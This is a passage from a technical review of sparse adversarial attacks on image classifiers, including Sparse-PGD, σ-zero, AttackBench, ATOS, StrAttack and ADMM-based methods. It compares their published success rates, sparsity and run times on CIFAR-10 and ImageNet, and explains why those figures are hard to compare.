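The second of those tests comes from *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024), which, like SAPF, separates where an image changes from how much it changes. The perturbation is $\delta = p \odot m$, where $p$ holds the magnitudes and the mask $m$ has one binary entry for each pixel. SAPF finds its mask with lp-Box ADMM, whereas Sparse-PGD gives every pixel a continuous score, selects the $k$ pixels with the highest scores and updates the scores by gradient steps.

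Selecting the top $k$ has no useful derivative, because a slight change in a score usually leaves the selection unchanged. Sparse-PGD therefore leaves this step out when it computes the scores' gradient. A pixel that just misses the top $k$ keeps its score and can enter later, so the scores preserve progress between iterations much as ADMM's dual variable does. If the attack hasn't succeeded and the selection stays the same for three iterations, the algorithm draws new random scores.

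The magnitude update has two versions. One changes only the selected pixels, and the other also updates unselected pixels so that they have useful values if they are selected later. The next table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each network still classified correctly when an attack could change 20 pixels, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. PGD₀ takes gradient steps and keeps the $k$ largest changes. Sparse-RS uses random search without gradients.

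| Training of the network | No attack | SparseFool | PGD₀ | Sparse-PGD, better version | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.9 | 17.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against L-infinity attacks | 92.4 | 49.4 | 26.9 | 9.9 | 6.7 |
| Against L1 attacks | 80.7 | 65.4 | 39.8 | 17.9 | 25.0 |
| Against Sparse-PGD | 89.8 | 88.3 | 86.1 | 81.7 | 61.8 |

On the standard network, three of the four attacks succeed almost every time, so the differences between them appear only on robustly trained networks. The last row also shows that a white-box attack can overstate a network's robustness. The network keeps 81.7% accuracy under Sparse-PGD, but random search, which uses much less information about the network, reduces it to 61.8%. Training made the network more resistant to gradient-based sparse attacks than to sparse changes in general.

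Zhong and Liu didn't include SAPF in this comparison. Including it would have shown how two solvers perform on nearly the same mask problem. They note that SparseFool doesn't strictly control the number of changes, so a test with a fixed limit puts it at a disadvantage.

### Smoothed counts

σ-zero's smoothed count, the sum of $\delta_i^2/(\delta_i^2 + \sigma)$, uses $\sigma = 0.001$. A change of 0.3 then counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.03 as 0.47, so gradient descent can lower the count by shrinking small changes.

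The attack then removes the smallest changes by hard thresholding. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises after each iteration in which the attack succeeds and falls after each one in which it fails. ADMM's L0 attack instead keeps its cut-off $\sqrt{2/\rho}$ fixed for a whole run. In the two-pixel example, a cut-off that was too high kept erasing successful changes, and the run cycled forever. σ-zero would lower its threshold after such failures. It also keeps the sparsest successful change it has found.

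Cinà and colleagues gave each attack about 1,000 iterations and counted any wrong label as a success. The table shows the median number of colour values that σ-zero and four other attacks changed.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, trained with extra data | CIFAR-10, trained against L1 attacks | ImageNet, standard ResNet-18 | Seconds per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 11 | 32 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 16 | 34 | 7 | 232 |
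| VFGA | 24 | 51 | 14 | 1.2 |
| FMN | 26 | 52 | 12 | 0.7 |
| EAD | 90 | 800 | 460 | 4.1 |

The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. It changes nearly as few input values as σ-zero but takes about 200 times as long on ImageNet. EAD, which penalises L1 and L2 together, is much less sparse than the other attacks. Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with attacks that work within a fixed limit on the number of changed values. σ-zero had the highest success rate in 17 of 18 settings, and a version of Sparse-PGD had the highest in the other. None of the 11 rival attacks uses ADMM.

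### Benchmarks that leave ADMM out

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tried to make such comparisons fairer. They wrapped each network in code that counts every forward and backward pass, stopped each attack after 2,000 passes per image and kept the best result it had found. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, all untargeted.

They rank attacks by how close each comes to the best known result. For each attack, they plot the share of images that the network still classifies correctly against the permitted size of the change. Let $A$ be the area under this curve, $A^*$ the area for an imaginary attack that takes the smallest successful change found by any method on each image, and $B$ the area if no attack ever succeeded. The score is

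$$\frac{B - A}{B - A^*},$$

which is 100% for an attack that always matches the best result. For L0 attacks, σ-zero scored 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, FMN came second with 85.3%, followed by VFGA with 80.2% and PGD₀ with 66.7%.

None of the six L0 implementations in the benchmark uses ADMM. The most similar is PDPGD, a primal-dual method that also uses proximal steps. It scored only 39.3% for L0 on CIFAR-10 but ranked first for L1 with 93.2%. PDPGD smooths the L0 count instead of thresholding it exactly, so its low L0 score is weak evidence of how ADMM would perform. ADMM's L0 attack has no current ranking in this benchmark or in the σ-zero and Sparse-PGD comparisons.

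A high score also doesn't prove that an attack is close to the true minimum, because $A^*$ depends on which attacks are in the pool. If an ADMM attack found sparser changes on some images, σ-zero's score would fall. Three of the benchmark's authors also designed σ-zero, and two of those three helped design FMN, the other leading L0 attack. The code is public, so others can check the ranking.

An ADMM attack with the linearised step would test ADMM more fairly in the benchmark than the existing attack, because it could fit about 1,000 rounds into the limit of 2,000 passes. The existing attack takes 1,000 Adam steps per round, which would use up the limit in the first round, when the sparse copy is still zero. The complete L0 search would take 90 times the limit.

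An attack's score also depends on its implementation. Cinà and colleagues found that one L1 attack, APGD, scored 90.9% with its original code and about 26% in another library. The library's version used five random starts by default instead of one, and ran out of passes before it could try small changes.

### A newer test of StrAttack

One comparison from October 2025 does include an ADMM attack. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, present ATOS, which counts changed regions with the smooth function

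$$\sum_{G}\Big(1 - \exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert\delta_G\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\Big).$$

A region whose change has length 0.3 adds 0.04 to this sum when $\sigma$ is 1 and 0.99 when $\sigma$ is 0.1. ATOS starts with a large $\sigma$, which makes the function convex over the permitted changes, and usually halves it after every 200 gradient steps. The homotopy attack gradually lowers the penalty on changes, while ATOS gradually makes its approximation of the count more accurate. At the end, ATOS rounds pixels to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file, which removes changes smaller than about 0.002.

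The table compares ATOS with StrAttack when both favour compact regions and small changes. The harder goal is to make the network predict the label to which it assigns the lowest probability. Heshmati and colleagues don't give a unit for running time, but the ratios between the times are still meaningful.

| Network and goal | StrAttack success | Pixels changed, StrAttack | Pixels changed, ATOS | Time, StrAttack | Time, ATOS |
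|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 100% | 170 | 101 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, least likely label | 100% | 301 | 172 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet ResNet-152, any wrong label | 100% | 9,324 | 1,342 | 11.6 | 6.5 |
| ImageNet ResNet-152, least likely label | 97.9% | 22,894 | 3,455 | 11.6 | 12.4 |
| ImageNet ViT, any wrong label | 100% | 6,111 | 1,249 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet ViT, least likely label | 100% | 17,672 | 3,829 | 4.9 | 10.1 |

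ATOS succeeded every time and changed 41% to 86% fewer pixels than StrAttack. Its largest change to any value was also smaller on average. StrAttack was faster in three of the six settings and rarely failed, so this test gives little support to the claim that StrAttack is slow or unstable.

On CIFAR-10, Heshmati and colleagues also ran an attack they call Homotopy. It succeeded on 63% of images for any wrong label and 51% for the least likely one, and took more than a thousand times as long as StrAttack. This reverses the order Zhu and colleagues found in 2021. However, Heshmati and colleagues describe the attack as "perturbation factorization", the idea behind SAPF, so it isn't clear which of the two they ran. If it was SAPF, the failures would support the complaint about instability after all.

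They also applied StrAttack to two robustly trained ImageNet networks. It fooled both in every case they describe, but they illustrate these results with two photographs and don't report how many pixels it changed.

### Why the published counts don't line up

Attacks on the same network can rank differently for sparsity depending on whether researchers count the colour values changed or the pixels changed. On CIFAR-10, one version of ATOS changed 14 colour values across 10 pixels, while another changed 18 values across only 6 pixels. The table lists the main differences between the comparisons.

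| Comparison | Goal | Unit | Limit on each change | ADMM attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | targeted and untargeted | values | about 0.05 | StrAttack, SAPF |
| Cinà and colleagues, σ-zero | untargeted | values | valid pixel range | none |
| Cinà and colleagues, AttackBench | untargeted | values | valid pixel range | none |
| Zhong and Liu | untargeted | pixels | valid pixel range | none |
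| Heshmati and colleagues, regions | any label and least likely label | pixels and regions | penalised | StrAttack |

The number of values an attack changes depends on its goal and on how the network was trained. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 93% accuracy, the homotopy attack changed 74 values when any wrong label was acceptable and 248 when it had to produce a chosen label. On ImageNet, σ-zero's median rose from 5 values on a standard network to 23 on one of the robust networks.

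ADMM's original L0 results are hard to compare with these newer figures. On CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues reported that ADMM changed 8.25 values for the easiest label and 31.2 for the hardest. On a network of almost the same accuracy, ATOS changed 14 values for any wrong label and 35 for the least likely one. ADMM changed fewer values in both cases, but so did Carlini and Wagner's attack from 2016, with 8.6 and 34.4. The gap may therefore come from the networks and images, and ADMM also used far more gradient steps.

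Tuning is harder to compare. σ-zero kept the same settings on every network, and AttackBench used each attack's default settings. Heshmati and colleagues searched for good settings for every method, and Zhu and colleagues tuned StrAttack and SAPF to a particular size of change. Default settings favour attacks that need little tuning, and ADMM's L0 attack needs more because it involves a search over $\rho$.

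### Where splitting still helps

Proximal gradient descent needs an exact solution for all the nonsmooth terms together. This is easy for a penalty on each changed value combined with pixel limits, because each entry can be solved separately. It is also easy for a penalty on each changed region if the regions don't overlap. Zhu and colleagues used such a region penalty and changed an average of 5.5 out of 80 regions on CIFAR-10 and 8.7 out of 423 on ImageNet.

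When regions overlap, changing one affects its neighbours, and the combined step usually has no simple formula. ADMM can keep every update simple by giving each term its own copy of the perturbation, though this takes more memory. ATOS instead smooths the count of overlapping regions, and Zhong and Liu use a mask that selects whole patches rather than pixels. But ADMM can handle several penalties at once without smoothing any of them.

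PGD₀ also enforces a hard limit of $k$ changes, but without splitting. Binary variables are harder to handle, because the solver needs a continuous variable that accumulates steps too small to flip a bit. Sparse-PGD uses its scores for this, while lp-Box ADMM uses fractional bits and dual variables, which also let it add further constraints, such as a limit on flips.

The freedom to replace the loss step is a more distinctive advantage of ADMM. An attacker without gradients could use estimated ones in proximal gradient descent just as easily as in ADMM. Bayesian optimisation, however, doesn't take gradient steps. It models the function it minimises from a small number of queries, and including the count of nonzero entries, which jumps whenever an entry leaves zero, would make that function much harder to model. ADMM handles the count in a separate step, so Bayesian optimisation only has to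 minimise the loss plus a squared distance.
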